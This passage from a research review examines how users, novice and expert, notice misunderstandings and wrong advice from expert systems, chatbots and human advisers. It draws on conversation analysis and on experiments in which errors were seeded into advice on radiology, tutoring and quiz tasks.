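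A passive user carries out the program's instructions and enters the results. An active user also asks why the program requests a particular measurement and whether the reading is plausible, and so has more chances to notice an early mistake. But asking such questions takes some knowledge of the equipment, and a novice who is as attentive as a technician may still have no grounds for suspecting a reading. Novices can therefore fill only the passive role, in which an early mistake seems most likely to go unnoticed.

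### Chatbots in long conversations

A chatbot would have had one advantage with the photocopying pair, because people readily type remarks such as "So it made four of the first?", and a model could reply that the feeder takes all the pages together. Much of what Suchman had to put in her first column is available to a chatbot if the user types it. But a text chatbot has no sensors, so it would not have registered that the cover was closed unless someone told it.

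The outcome then depends on whether the model uses a late remark to revise an early assumption. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* by dividing tasks that models usually receive whole across several messages. In one school arithmetic problem, a boy wants 60 snowballs. He makes 20 an hour, and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the paper's printed example, the first message asks only how long he needs to get ready for a snowball fight, and the last mentions the melting. A model that answers just before the last message will give three hours. The right answer is five, because eight snowballs melt every hour and he gains only 12.

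Laban and colleagues prepared between 90 and 120 such instructions for each of six tasks, which included writing Python functions and database queries. They ran more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models. Another language model played the user and revealed at most one piece of information per message. The models averaged 90 percent when they received the whole instruction at once and 65 percent when it came in pieces. Performance fell even in two-turn conversations.

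Most of the loss was in reliability. Across runs of the same task, the best runs got slightly worse, while the gap between the best and worst runs widened considerably. Two users with identical problems could therefore get very different answers. The models tended to fill in missing details with assumptions and offer a complete solution too early. They then relied on that solution when new information arrived.

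This failure differs from the garden path at the copier because the simulated users gave incomplete information but made no mistakes. The two failures can easily combine, though. A novice who guesses at a pulled muscle, like the patient in the script by Hua and colleagues, may well take advice for a strain as a sign that the guess was right, just as the copier's users took a new display as a sign that their last action was right.

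The simulation made the tasks easier for the models in some ways. It always supplied enough information to solve the task, and it stopped as soon as the model gave a correct answer, so a model could make several attempts in a long conversation. Laban and colleagues think real conversations probably go worse. But nobody told the models that more information was coming, which a real user might do, and most of the tasks were unlike asking for advice. The strongest models tested are also more than a year old.

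Research from 2026 suggests that the problem persists, although researchers disagree about its cause. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute the drop in performance to a gap between what the user intends and what the model takes the user to intend, rather than to inherent unreliability in the models. They report that a method for closing this gap substantially reduced the drop across several models. If they are right, better design could remove much of the problem without more capable models. A novice using an ordinary chatbot today still faces the same wrong answer, whichever explanation is correct.

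Another cause may be the model's own earlier replies, which normally stay in the text it processes at each turn. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) repeated the arithmetic test and got results in line with those of Laban and colleagues. It then deleted the model's past replies and kept only the user's messages, and performance partly recovered. In the cases that improved, the earlier replies had often distracted or confused the model.

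Opening a new conversation and stating all the facts together may therefore help, even if the user hasn't found the error. This discards the model's wrong assumption, but a user who has misunderstood the problem will carry that misunderstanding into the new conversation. A user who doesn't suspect that anything is wrong also has no reason to start again.

*Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a benchmark for extended dialogue, found that inconspicuous requirements from early in a conversation lost their influence as it went on. A user who mentions an allergy once, in passing, might get suitable advice at first and unsuitable advice ten messages later. The models also confused items mentioned long before with more recent ones that seemed to fit. They went ahead with tasks even when the stated preconditions had not been met, and longer reasoning reduced this error only a little. The best single model scored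 77.2 percent on the benchmark.

A user who suspects a mistake can object. Conversation researchers use the term "repair" for noticing and correcting a misunderstanding. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026) covers four-turn conversations that included some unsolvable questions and some misleading objections from the user. Each model was unreliable in its own way, and the nicknames in the title suggest overconfidence in one and excessive doubt in another. A novice who challenges an answer and sees it change therefore can't be certain that the new answer is better.

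*Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026), reviewing earlier research, reports that language models struggle to correct themselves without outside feedback but can often fix an error once they are told where it is. Novices are poorly equipped to locate the error. The user with the three-page document could have told a chatbot that the machine would not copy her second page, but she would have had no reason to mention how she loaded the first, because she thought that step had worked.

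## How human experts catch misunderstandings, and when they miss them

In an exchange that Suchman takes from medical research, a doctor asked a patient about palpitations. The patient said no, and added that their feet didn't hurt but sometimes swelled. The doctor explained that palpitations are when your heart beats very fast and you feel you can't catch your breath. The patient said no again.

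The first "no" was a valid answer, and a program that asked a yes-or-no question would have recorded it. Only the unprompted remark about feet showed that the patient had misunderstood the word. The record would have been right by luck, but a patient whose heart did race could have given the same first answer. Suchman points out that if the doctor had let the remark pass, the conversation would have appeared to continue without trouble.

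When a speaker finishes a remark, the listener can let it stand, for instance by saying "uh huh", or start a repair by questioning it. In another of Suchman's examples, someone counting aloud jumps from six to eleven, and the listener asks "Eleven?", which shows exactly where the problem is, whereas "Huh?" would leave the speaker to find it. Either way, the listener must first notice something odd. A novice often doesn't, as with the patient with the swollen feet, and then the expert has to start the repair.

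An expert guiding a novice can give a short instruction, watch or listen for signs of misunderstanding, and rephrase if there are any. If that doesn't help, the expert may question the novice's original request.

### Instructors and apprentices

In the 1970s, researchers at the Stanford Research Institute set out to build a program that could guide an inexperienced apprentice through assembling and repairing machinery. They collected dialogues between two people, one acting as the expert and the other as the apprentice, who assembled an air compressor with only a limited view of each other. In a 1979 analysis of these dialogues, which Suchman reviews, Grosz treated a shared focus on the task as the condition for success. While both people are attending to the same part of the machine, "the screw" is enough to identify the screw the expert means. If they are attending to different parts, the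 phrase still sounds clear to both of them, and the apprentice may loosen the wrong screw.

Burke (1982), also in Suchman's review, compared instructors who explained how to assemble a toy water pump face to face, by telephone, on audio tape and in writing. Whether the apprentice could respond mattered more than whether the instructor spoke or wrote. Instructors who couldn't get a response tended to over-explain, apparently to prevent every possible mistake. Face-to-face instructors began with a minimal description and watched what the apprentice did before deciding whether to say more.

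On the telephone, the instructors had to listen instead. The apprentices either said they had understood, repeated the instruction, or restated it in a different form. A restatement is probably the most useful of these signs, because the instructor can compare its meaning with the original. Someone who says "okay" may have understood nothing, and a repetition shows only that the apprentice heard the words.

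Typing seems to reduce this checking. Cohen's *The Pragmatics of Referring and the Modality of Communication* (1984) compared instruction by telephone and by keyboard. According to Suchman's summary, instructors on the telephone were more likely to ask the apprentice to find a part before saying what to do with it, and they often asked whether a step had worked. Instructors who typed usually named the part and the action in one instruction, unless there had already been a mix-up over which part they meant. With typed instructions, an apprentice may therefore use the wrong part before anyone notices.

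Experts can also notice a misunderstanding when a novice fails to respond. In a career-counselling interview that Suchman takes from Erickson and Shultz, a counsellor read out a student's past courses and the student gave the grade for each. The counsellor then moved on to the current semester in the same way. At "English 101?" the student's expression changed, but the student didn't answer or nod. The counsellor explained that the student was taking this course now, and the student nodded. A moment later the counsellor read out Biology 102, the student said that it was 112, and the counsellor corrected the record. Although the student had missed the move to the current semester, the student knew which courses were on the timetable. Novices can correct an expert on facts they know first-hand if the expert states those facts aloud and gives them a chance to answer.

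### Negotiating the problem and the solution

In the cases so far, the expert has known what the novice is trying to do. People who ask for advice are often less settled on what they want. In *User Participation in the Reasoning Processes of Expert Systems*, Pollack, Hirschberg and Webber (1982) analysed transcripts of a radio programme on which callers asked an expert for financial advice. They described the conversations as negotiations in which both sides had goals and strategies. They argued that an expert system would need to let users steer the dialogue, and to consider their goals and expectations when interpreting and answering their remarks.

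Finin, Joshi and Webber, in *Natural Language Interactions with Artificial Experts* (1986), give examples of what people do before they accept advice. A house buyer who is told that the contract should contain an "engineering inspection clause" asks what that is. The adviser explains that an engineer will examine the house at the buyer's expense, and that if repairs would cost more than an agreed amount, the owner must pay for them or let the buyer withdraw. Someone else checks the advice by restating it, asking, "So you roll it over, in other words?" Another changes the problem by asking what would happen if the wedding were postponed until January 1.

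In another example, a tax adviser tells a taxpayer to file as a single person. "Even though I'm married?" the taxpayer asks. The adviser says yes, because the marriage came after the tax year. The taxpayer evidently thought that filing status depended on current marital status. Without the chance to object, the taxpayer might have rejected correct advice and filed wrongly. MYCIN's WHY command could show the rule behind one of the program's questions, but it gave users no way to raise doubts based on something outside the program.

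The expert may also have to ask what the novice means by a word. Finin and colleagues reproduce a medical interview in which a patient reported bleeding, diarrhoea and what the patient took for haemorrhoids. When the doctor asked how the patient had known about the haemorrhoids, the patient described two little lumps. Later the doctor began to restate the complaint about diarrhoea, but stopped to ask what the patient meant by it. "Not diarrhea. I don't even know," the patient replied, and described feeling gassy and perhaps passing mucus.

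Some programs of the time could ask about a word that was missing from their vocabulary. One database program did not recognize "command", so its user told it to treat "who commands the Kennedy" as "who is the captain of the Kennedy". That method would not catch a misunderstanding of "diarrhoea", which would be in any medical program's vocabulary. The doctor knew the word but asked because the patient's story had become hard to put into words.

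Radio calls may overstate how fully experts explain themselves. Hutchby (1995) observes that such advice involves the caller, the expert, the studio host and the audience. An expert addressing thousands of listeners has reason to spell out what a single caller already understands. The transcripts show what advice-seekers can do when they get the chance, which may happen less often in an ordinary appointment.

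### Correcting a false belief

A novice can state a fact and a false belief in the same sentence. McCoy, in *Correcting Object-Related Misconceptions* (1984), gives the example of someone who has put money in a money market certificate "so I can get to it right away". The expert objects that a certificate ties up the money, and asks whether the person means a money market fund. McCoy wrote her examples as illustrations, but based her analysis on real conversations.

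A program could produce the first half of that reply by looking up certificates, but to produce the second half it has to work out where the mistake came from. McCoy's method searches for something that is similar to the certificate and has the property the user mentioned, and finds the fund. The program also needs a user model, an estimate of what this person believes. It can start with a typical user and revise the estimate during the conversation.

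The same kind of error can need different corrections. A student who thinks a whale is a fish may have been misled by its fins and its life in the water, so the teacher acknowledges these similarities, then explains that whales are warm-blooded and feed their young milk. Another student may think a tomato is a vegetable because it grows beside lettuce and beans, and saying only that it is a fruit doesn't correct that reasoning. When the program finds no likely source for a mistake, it can state the correct fact and wait for the user to object.

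McCoy assumed that the program's knowledge of the subject was complete and correct, and that any disagreement was therefore the user's mistake. When a user disagrees with a real system, the user may be right.

Mistaken plans are harder to correct than mistaken facts, because one correction can lead to another mistake. Quilici, Dyer and Flowers give an example in *Recognizing and Responding to Plan-Oriented Misconceptions* (1988), using a dialogue about UNIX, an operating system in which users type commands. A novice cannot delete a file and says he has checked that he owns it. The adviser explains that owning the file doesn't matter and that the novice needs permission to write in the directory containing it. The novice tries to give himself that permission but fails, and the adviser explains that only the directory's owner can grant it. The novice then wrongly concludes that he must own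 a directory to delete a file from it.

This second mistake comes from a true statement. Quilici and colleagues write such beliefs in the form *enables(S1, A, S2)*, meaning that state S1 is necessary for action A to produce state S2. In slightly simplified form, the beliefs are:

- **Novice:** *enables(owning the directory, delete command, file removed)*
- **Adviser:** *enables(write permission, delete command, file removed)*
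- **Adviser:** *enables(owning the directory, permission command, write permission)*

The novice thinks he must own the directory to delete the file, but he needs to own it only to get permission to write in it. If he already had that permission, he would not need to own it.

The program first checks whether it shares the novice's belief. If it doesn't, it searches its own beliefs for a reason why the novice may be wrong, and here it finds the one about write permission. It then looks for beliefs the novice may lack that would explain the error. The reply gives both explanations. In the dialogue, the adviser finally suggests something the novice had not thought of, asking somebody with permission to delete the file.

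This method requires the novice's beliefs in a form the program can use. Quilici and colleagues supplied them to the program and left extracting them from ordinary sentences to other work. They also allow that the program could adopt a belief if it cannot confirm that the belief is mistaken. That makes sense if the user knows something missing from the program, but it also means that a program with a gap in its knowledge can adopt a novice's error.

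Human experts sometimes correct a false belief without saying anything. In one of Suchman's examples, a patient said that chemotherapy wouldn't have any lasting effect on having children, then added, "will it?" The doctor was silent for 2.2 seconds. "It will?" the patient asked, and the doctor said, "I'm afraid so." The patient had expected reassurance and understood from the silence that the belief was wrong. Two users of the copier had also tried to interpret a silence, but the machine was silent only because it was waiting for them.

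### Troubleshooting by telephone

An expert on the telephone, like the photocopier program, cannot see what the user is doing, but the expert can still hold a conversation. For *Diagnosing machine problems on the phone*, O'Neill, Castellani and colleagues spent three weeks observing a European call centre that helped people with faulty copiers and printers. The callers generally used the machines but had little technical knowledge of them.

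Callers' first descriptions were usually incomplete. They mixed symptoms with guesses about the cause and complaints about other equipment. The troubleshooter had to find out relevant details that a caller might not think to mention, such as whether the original had been on the glass or in the document feeder. Callers often revealed the machine's history by accident, perhaps when one remarked in annoyance that an engineer had visited the week before.

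The troubleshooters also turned a caller's account into technical terms to search the company's knowledge base, then put the instructions they found there into language that suited the competence the caller had shown so far. They often asked standard questions while they searched, which kept the conversation going and gave them details they expected to need.

Callers often said that they had already tried a step. The troubleshooters treated this as weak evidence that the step was complete and often had them try it again, because a caller might have done only part of the procedure. To avoid an argument, they might add a new task, such as cleaning the sensors while looking for stuck paper. The copier's help system, by contrast, treated a closed cover as evidence that the user had followed all the instructions on the screen.

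Talking with callers did not fully make up for what the troubleshooters couldn't see. Callers got confused about which door to open or which side was the left. Few machines had a telephone beside them, so many callers had to walk back and forth between the two, and some refused to troubleshoot at all. Troubleshooters acted out the movements as they described them, consulted pictures, or went to look at a similar machine, but none of these showed them the current state of the caller's machine.

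Often nobody knew the cause until a remedy worked. If a fresh pack of paper cleared a jam, the old paper had probably been damp. The troubleshooters did not routinely tell callers the cause, so a caller could get the printer working without learning how to prevent another jam.

The study is better evidence of what the experts did than of how often it worked. It gives no success rate, and for legal reasons the researchers could record only the troubleshooters' side of the calls, so they took notes on the callers' side.

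The company also put its knowledge base online so customers could search it without calling. Their searches often returned long lists of possible solutions, and they rarely looked past the first 14 or so. The categories for narrowing the list did not always match how customers understood the problem. Even the troubleshooters sometimes had difficulty finding the right entry. O'Neill and colleagues responded by designing a search tool that recognizes synonyms and suggests ways to make a query more precise. The tool does part of the translation, but it cannot detect from a caller's hesitation that an instruction made no sense.

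### How human advisers fail

Experts do not always use the opportunities that conversation gives them to catch misunderstandings. Woods describes two studies by Alty and Coombs of advisory services for university computer users. In the unsatisfactory consultations, the adviser kept control, asked for specific facts, thought them over and offered a solution with little explanation of how he had reached it. This usually solved a problem, but often one that was only similar to the user's actual problem. Woods noted that these consultations closely resembled those with his hypothetical computer consultant.

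In the better consultations, the adviser and the person seeking advice shared control and worked out together which facts mattered. But these advice seekers were experienced computer users who had their own task and needed a specialist in the local system. They knew enough to contribute to the diagnosis, so the result doesn't show that novices would be treated the same way or could make use of such treatment. Even a novice can say what the solution is for, but an adviser won't learn this without asking.

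Medical interviews give doctors even more control. Suchman cites Frankel's finding that 99 percent of physicians' utterances in these interviews were questions, while patients mostly answered. After each answer, the doctor chooses the next topic. Doctors have long complained that patients hide important information until the consultation is nearly over. Beckman and Frankel (1983) traced this to the doctors' behaviour at the start. Once a patient mentioned a symptom, the doctor tended to begin asking questions to test a hypothesis about it, and the patient could hardly raise another symptom without leaving a question unanswered.

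The patients in these interviews generally did not know that the doctor was trying to identify a chief complaint, so they could cooperate only by answering each question as it came. A patient with three symptoms may honestly answer ten questions about the first and never mention the others. To the doctor, this looks like a novice leaving things out, but the doctor's questions helped cause the omission.

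People can also leave a conversation satisfied and discover only later that they disagree about what was said. Suchman notes that speakers constantly judge whether a possible misunderstanding is worth clearing up. A busy adviser will presumably let more of them pass. Garden paths therefore occur between people too, and their source can be just as hard to trace when they are discovered.

It is also hard for a novice to tell a careful adviser from a careless one. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) asked 157 people to plan a course schedule with a simulated human adviser. In three of the six versions of the task, the adviser initially missed that a requested course was invalid. The adviser or an AI assistant then corrected the error, so everyone received a valid schedule. Participants still had less trust in advisers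 who had missed the error and were less willing to consult them again. Trust in the assistant did not rise when it had caught the mistake.

Participants had good reason to rate those advisers lower, since someone who overlooks one invalid course may overlook another. But they could see the error only because the study exposed it. If nobody had corrected it, they would presumably have trusted the adviser as much as before and left with an invalid schedule. People who judge advisers by visible mistakes can therefore prefer one who leaves errors uncorrected to one who corrects them openly.

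### What chatbots do with the user's assumptions

A chatbot can make most of these repairs, since it can question, rephrase and restate, but it may not do so unprompted. The models that Hua and colleagues tested usually gave advice in their first reply, even though the user was there to answer questions. In this they were more like Burke's instructors who had to write everything down in advance than the ones who worked face to face.

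The same models accepted the patient's guess that the cause was a pulled muscle but corrected most of the unsafe plans. A wrong guess at the cause may be harder to recognize as something to correct than a dangerous plan, because it looks like part of the patient's description of the problem. Four scripts and three models are too few to establish this, but the effect of relatives' reassurance on ChatGPT Health's advice is consistent with it.

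Correcting the user once may not be enough, because a model may abandon correct advice too readily when the user objects. When asked "Even though I'm married?", the tax adviser could keep to the advice and explain why being married made no difference. If a chatbot changes its advice in response to the same question, a novice who only wanted a reason gets a wrong answer.

A novice can make some misunderstandings easier to catch by doing what the telephone apprentices did. Before acting on a chatbot's instruction, the user can type what they think it means and what they are about to do. "I'm going to put page one in the feeder" would give the model evidence of the error that the copier's sensors missed, though the model would still have to recognize it.

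## Experiments in which users were given wrong advice

An expert system can give wrong advice even when the user has answered every question correctly, and the user can then avoid the mistake only by noticing that the advice is wrong. Researchers have studied how often people notice by giving them wrong advice and counting how many follow it. The errors are often seeded, meaning that the researchers insert them on purpose. Some of these experiments compare experienced users with less experienced ones, which gives an idea of how much experience protects them.

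### What an experienced user can check

An experienced user can often compare the advice with an independent answer. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes a quiz team that had to name the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. The players had already agreed on nitrogen, which is correct because boron is element 5, nitrogen is 7 and fluorine is 9. One AI system then suggested carbon with 93 percent confidence because of an arithmetic error in otherwise correct reasoning. Another suggested nitrogen with 87 percent confidence, and the team kept its answer. Someone who knew no chemistry would have had to choose between the two suggestions, and the wrong one came with more confidence.

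Knowing the range of plausible answers takes less effort than working out the right one. A physician who regularly prescribes gentamicin would probably notice the error if MYCIN recommended 262 milligrams because the user had forgotten to specify pounds. She might well miss the error if it recommended 135 milligrams instead of 119, because 135 is within the usual range.

An experienced user also knows what the adviser should have asked. If a chatbot recommends rest for a sore calf before asking about recent travel, a doctor has reason to distrust the advice because the chatbot has not ruled out a blood clot. This is true even if the patient turns out to have a strained muscle.

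Finally, an experienced user remembers similar cases. *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems* (2026) summarizes older research showing that experts organize their knowledge so that they recognize meaningful patterns quickly, often without step-by-step analysis, and that these judgments are highly accurate within their specialties. A technician may sense that a suggested repair is wrong before he can explain why. But he may also reject correct advice when a fault resembles ones he remembers but has a different cause.

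### What novices go by instead

Lucassen (2013) modelled trust in online information as depending on the user's domain expertise, information skills and experience with the source. Novices lack domain expertise, but they may be good at spotting a badly written page or a missing reference, and they may know which websites have been reliable before. Such skills and experience help less with an advisory system, which presents right and wrong advice in the same format and under the same name.

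Labelling advice as coming from an expert system can make it more persuasive. In *Persuasiveness of expert systems*, Dijkstra, Liebrand and Timminga (1998) gave 84 people advice with the same arguments, attributed either to an expert system or to a human adviser. The participants considered expert systems more objective and rational than human advisers. They also thought a problem was easier when the advice was attributed to an expert system and appeared as if-then rules, and users who think a problem is easy have less reason to check the answer.

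A more recent experiment measured what people did as well as what they believed. In *Whom Do We Trust?*, Amiot, Charoy and Dinet (2023) asked 48 people 20 multiple-choice questions about wilderness survival, a subject they chose because few people know much about it. Half the participants believed they were messaging a chatbot and half a researcher called Hugo, but an experimenter sent the messages in both cases.

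On half of the questions, the assistant contradicted whatever answer the participant gave, sometimes with a hint. One question was about how to tell which plants are safe to eat. If a participant chose to put a small piece on the lip, the assistant could respond that some plants are lethal on contact. If the participant chose to eat what the birds eat, it could respond that birds digest food differently. Either hint sounds sensible to someone who doesn't know the answer.

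Participants followed the chatbot's advice 64 percent of the time and Hugo's 31 percent. They also argued more with Hugo, sending him 75 messages that justified an answer and the chatbot 4. Such messages can help an adviser notice a misunderstanding, so people who accept a chatbot's advice without arguing also give it fewer chances to notice one. The experiment cannot isolate the effect of the label, because Hugo also replied more slowly than the chatbot, in about 12 seconds rather than about two, and varied his wording more.

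In *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024), Schneiders, Seabrooke and colleagues found that lay people who did not know the source were more willing to act on legal advice from a language model than on advice from a lawyer. Something in the text must have made the difference, and fluent, confident wording is a plausible cause. However, *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no direct test of whether such wording makes people accept wrong advice.

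### Early experiments with expert systems

Will (1991) gave expert and novice engineers a faulty expert system for interpreting oil-well tests. The engineers were confident in their answer, although it was wrong. Their confidence suggests that using the system did not make them suspicious of it. It does not show whether the experts were harder to mislead than the novices, because that would require separate results for each group.

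In *User agreement with incorrect expert system advice* (1999), Dijkstra tested whether the Elaboration Likelihood Model, a theory from social psychology, could explain why users agree with incorrect advice. According to this theory, people who are able and willing to think about a message weigh its arguments, while others rely on simple cues such as who sent it.

Of 71 people who received incorrect advice, 36 agreed with it every time. These 36 reported less mental effort than the others, scored lower on questions about what they had read, and considered the cases easier. Dijkstra concluded that they had hardly studied the advice and had simply trusted the system. The participants' own responses determined the groups, however, so people who found the cases easy for some other reason may also have read less carefully.

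Amiot and colleagues cite this experiment for a different figure, 79 percent agreement with wrong advice on legal cases, even though participants also had a correct analysis by an attorney. Both figures can be right if 79 percent is the share of all decisions. If everyone also judged the same number of cases, the 35 people who disagreed at least once would still have agreed about 57 percent of the time.

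The attorney's analysis makes the result more worrying for novices. These users had a correct answer in front of them and did not have to produce their own, but to benefit from it they had to read both opinions closely enough to see which was better.

### Radiologists and other physicians

Medical experiments make it easier to compare levels of experience. In *Do as AI Say*, Gaube and colleagues (2021) gave radiologists, and physicians with less experience of reading chest X-rays, a set of these X-rays with diagnostic advice, some of it inaccurate. Human experts had prepared all of the advice, but the researchers attributed some of it to an AI system. The radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought it came from an AI, while the other physicians did not. Inaccurate advice led to worse diagnoses whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human, so the radiologists' lower opinion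 of AI advice did not protect them from wrong advice.

A mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gives a clearer measure of experience. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a category on a standard scale. They believed that a new AI product was suggesting the categories, but the researchers had made up the suggestions. The first ten were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

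With correct suggestions, the least experienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of the mammograms correctly, the moderately experienced 81.3 percent and the very experienced 82.3 percent. With wrong suggestions, the rates fell to 19.8, 24.8 and 45.5 percent. The gap between the least and most experienced radiologists was therefore less than three percentage points when the suggestion was right and almost 26 when it was wrong. Even the most experienced miscategorized more than half of the mammograms with a wrong suggestion.

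These figures probably overstate the damage done by the wrong suggestions. They compare wrong suggestions with right ones, so part of the fall comes from radiologists losing the help of a right suggestion. A system that is wrong in 30 percent of cases is also a poor one, but a better system would give longer runs of correct suggestions, which could make users less watchful when an error came.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study in which 223 health professionals were significantly less accurate with incorrect AI recommendations than without advice. The review also reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong output more often, and that people defer more when advice is harder to verify. If so, even experts are likely to miss more errors in difficult cases, where they also have the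 most reason to ask for advice.

Language models seem to have a similar effect. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a 2025 study, physicians received lists of possible diagnoses that a model had generated from admission records. The lists significantly improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists. When the model's output was biased, much of this improvement disappeared.

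### Tutors and untrained judges

*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that novices' readiness to accept advice can both help and harm them. In this tutoring experiment, 47 professionally trained tutors and 48 people recruited online judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. Effective praise links a particular achievement to the student's effort, so "good job" is not enough. Two senior tutors and a learning scientist had decided the right answers beforehand.

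All participants completed a short training module and then judged 20 responses in each of five conditions. One condition had no AI. In another, participants saw a label from GPT-4 that classified each response as effective or not. The other three, which are not in the table, added explanations. In every condition with AI, 4 of the 20 labels were wrong, none of them among the first five.

| | Tutors | Non-tutors |
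|---|---|---|
| Errors where GPT-4 was wrong, label hidden | 51.6% | 53.6% |
| Errors where GPT-4 was wrong, label shown | 66.0% | 75.5% |
| Errors where GPT-4 was right, label hidden | 25.1% | 22.3% |
| Errors where GPT-4 was right, label shown | 20.6% | 13.4% |
| Overall accuracy, label hidden | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| Overall accuracy, label shown | 70.3% | 74.2% |

The non-tutors followed both right and wrong labels more often than the tutors did. This helped their accuracy because right labels were four times as common as wrong ones. The difference in accuracy with labels alone could be due to chance, but over all five conditions, including the one without AI, non-tutors averaged 74.7 percent and tutors 71.2 percent, a statistically significant difference. Both groups would have been more accurate if they had accepted every label, since 80 percent of the labels were right.

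The tutors were hardly experts, since they were 22 years old on average and, without AI, did no better than the non-tutors. The experiment therefore can't show what happens when experienced users know more than novices, but it suggests that training can make people more resistant to advice without making them better at the task.

Another difficulty is that GPT-4 tended to fail where people also failed. The first row of the table shows that, without any advice, both groups got more than half of their answers wrong on the responses that GPT-4 misjudged, but only about a quarter wrong on the rest. A user's independent answer is therefore a weak check on an adviser that tends to make mistakes on the same cases.

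The table also allows a rough estimate of how many people the labels swayed, assuming that nobody changed an answer to disagree with GPT-4. Among non-tutors who would have disagreed with a right label, about 40 percent changed their answer when they saw it, compared with about 47 percent of those who would have disagreed with a wrong label. For tutors, the figures are about 18 and 30 percent. Tutors kept their own answers more often, but neither group resisted wrong labels more than right ones.

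### Experienced quiz players

The quiz players who kept nitrogen as their answer were among 23 experienced players whom Gor and colleagues teamed with AI systems in two tournaments. The players had competed for about three years on average, and several had appeared on national game shows. There was no group of novices. The 16 AI systems were 30 to 80 percent accurate and ran on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now well behind the best.

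For part of each game, the human players agreed on an answer before they saw suggestions from two AI teammates, each with a confidence score and an explanation. They could then keep their answer, adopt a suggestion or give a different answer. They gave up a correct answer for a wrong suggestion 1.7 percent of the time. They missed 3.9 percent of their opportunities to replace a wrong answer with a correct suggestion. Their first answers were right 42.8 percent of the time and their final answers 81.7 percent.

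Much of these players' large apparent advantage over the radiologists in resisting wrong advice may come from what the researchers counted. A team could count as misled only if its first answer was right. In about half of the cases, the players had no answer or little confidence in the one they had, and they then adopted an AI answer 96.3 percent of the time. The AI was right in 73.4 percent of those cases. On questions outside their knowledge, experienced players almost always accepted the AI's suggestions, much as a novice might.

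The teams still had some ways to judge a suggestion. When the two systems disagreed, teams became better at choosing the right one over the tournament, improving from 27.1 percent to 75.0 percent. They had seen how each system performed in earlier rounds. They could also recognize an absurd answer. One system answered "Willy Wonka" with 90 percent confidence to a clue about a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat. The correct answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to stop that system from answering on its own.

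Agreement was a less reliable sign of a correct answer. Players missed the right answer 64.5 percent of the time when one AI system gave it but the other repeated their own wrong answer. When both systems agreed on a wrong answer, players gave up a correct answer more than 10 percent of the time, compared with 1.7 percent overall. An independent answer protects users less when another adviser seems to confirm the mistake.

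The table brings together the main experiments with wrong advice.

| Task | Users | How often the advice was wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil-well tests (Will) | Expert and novice engineers | The system was faulty | Users were confident in a wrong answer |
| Legal cases (Dijkstra) | 71 people | Result covers incorrect advice only | 36 agreed every time |
| Chest X-rays (Gaube and colleagues) | Radiologists and less specialized physicians | Some of the time | Diagnoses were worse with inaccurate advice |
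| Mammograms (Dratsch and colleagues) | 27 radiologists at three levels of experience | 30% of the last 40 cases | 19.8%, 24.8% and 45.5% right despite wrong advice, in order of rising experience |
| Tutors' praise (Chen and colleagues) | 47 tutors and 48 non-tutors | 20% | 66.0% of tutors' and 75.5% of non-tutors' answers followed wrong labels |
| Quiz questions (Gor and colleagues) | 23 experienced players | About 41% for an AI picked at random | Players gave up 1.7% of their correct answers |

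The results in the last column are not directly comparable, because the tutoring figures include people who would have made the same mistake without advice, while the quiz figure excludes them. A developer who wants to know whether experience helps should compare groups within an experiment, as Dratsch and colleagues did, rather than compare the quiz players' 1.7 percent with the non-tutors' 75.5 percent.

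### When experts reject good advice

Experience can also lead users to reject correct advice, which is called underreliance. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) reviews earlier research in which experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis. Those who dismissed the advice were also more likely to reach a wrong diagnosis. Their independent first diagnosis should have protected them, but they kept it when it was wrong.

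People's beliefs about their own knowledge may matter as much as their actual knowledge. In *I Can Do Better Than Your AI*, 529 people played a decision-making game with an intelligent assistant. Those who said they were more familiar with the task reported more trust in the assistant but followed its advice less. A company that asks its experts whether they trust a system may therefore be misled about whether they use its advice.

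Gor and colleagues found that strong quiz teams tended to reject too much help and weak teams to accept too much, while middling teams struck the best balance. In another part of the game, AI teammates could answer on their own unless the team silenced them. Eight of the nine teams scored more by sometimes silencing them. The ninth, a strong team, silenced them too readily and lost points that the AI teammates would have won.

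A randomized trial from 2024 suggests that much advice can go unused. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes the trial, in which 50 physicians worked through written cases, half of them with a language model as well as their usual resources. The median score was 76 percent for the physicians with the model and 74 percent for the others, which was not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

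These scores do not distinguish physicians who rejected a good suggestion from those who never got one. Some may have asked the model narrow questions instead of giving it the whole case, as several participants did in the Oxford study. The blood-disorder study has a similar ambiguity. Specialists who gain nothing from a model may be ignoring it, which would be underreliance, or they may already know what is in its answers, which would not.

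In *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020), 68 novice and 12 experienced physicians thought aloud while they diagnosed cases with an AI system that gave both correct and incorrect advice. Some ignored correct advice, and some failed to recognize incorrect advice. Because so few of the physicians were experienced, the study is better evidence of how people reason about advice than of how often experts make these mistakes.

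### Caution and the ability to tell right from wrong

Users may accept fewer wrong suggestions because they accept fewer suggestions of every kind, not because they are better at recognizing wrong ones. In the tutoring experiment, tutors shown labels alone agreed with 79.4 percent of the right labels and 66.0 percent of the wrong ones, a gap of about 13 percentage points. Non-tutors agreed with 86.6 and 75.5 percent, a gap of about 11 points. Perfect discrimination would give a gap of 100 points. The tutors were mainly more cautious than the non-tutors, and hardly better at telling right labels from wrong ones.

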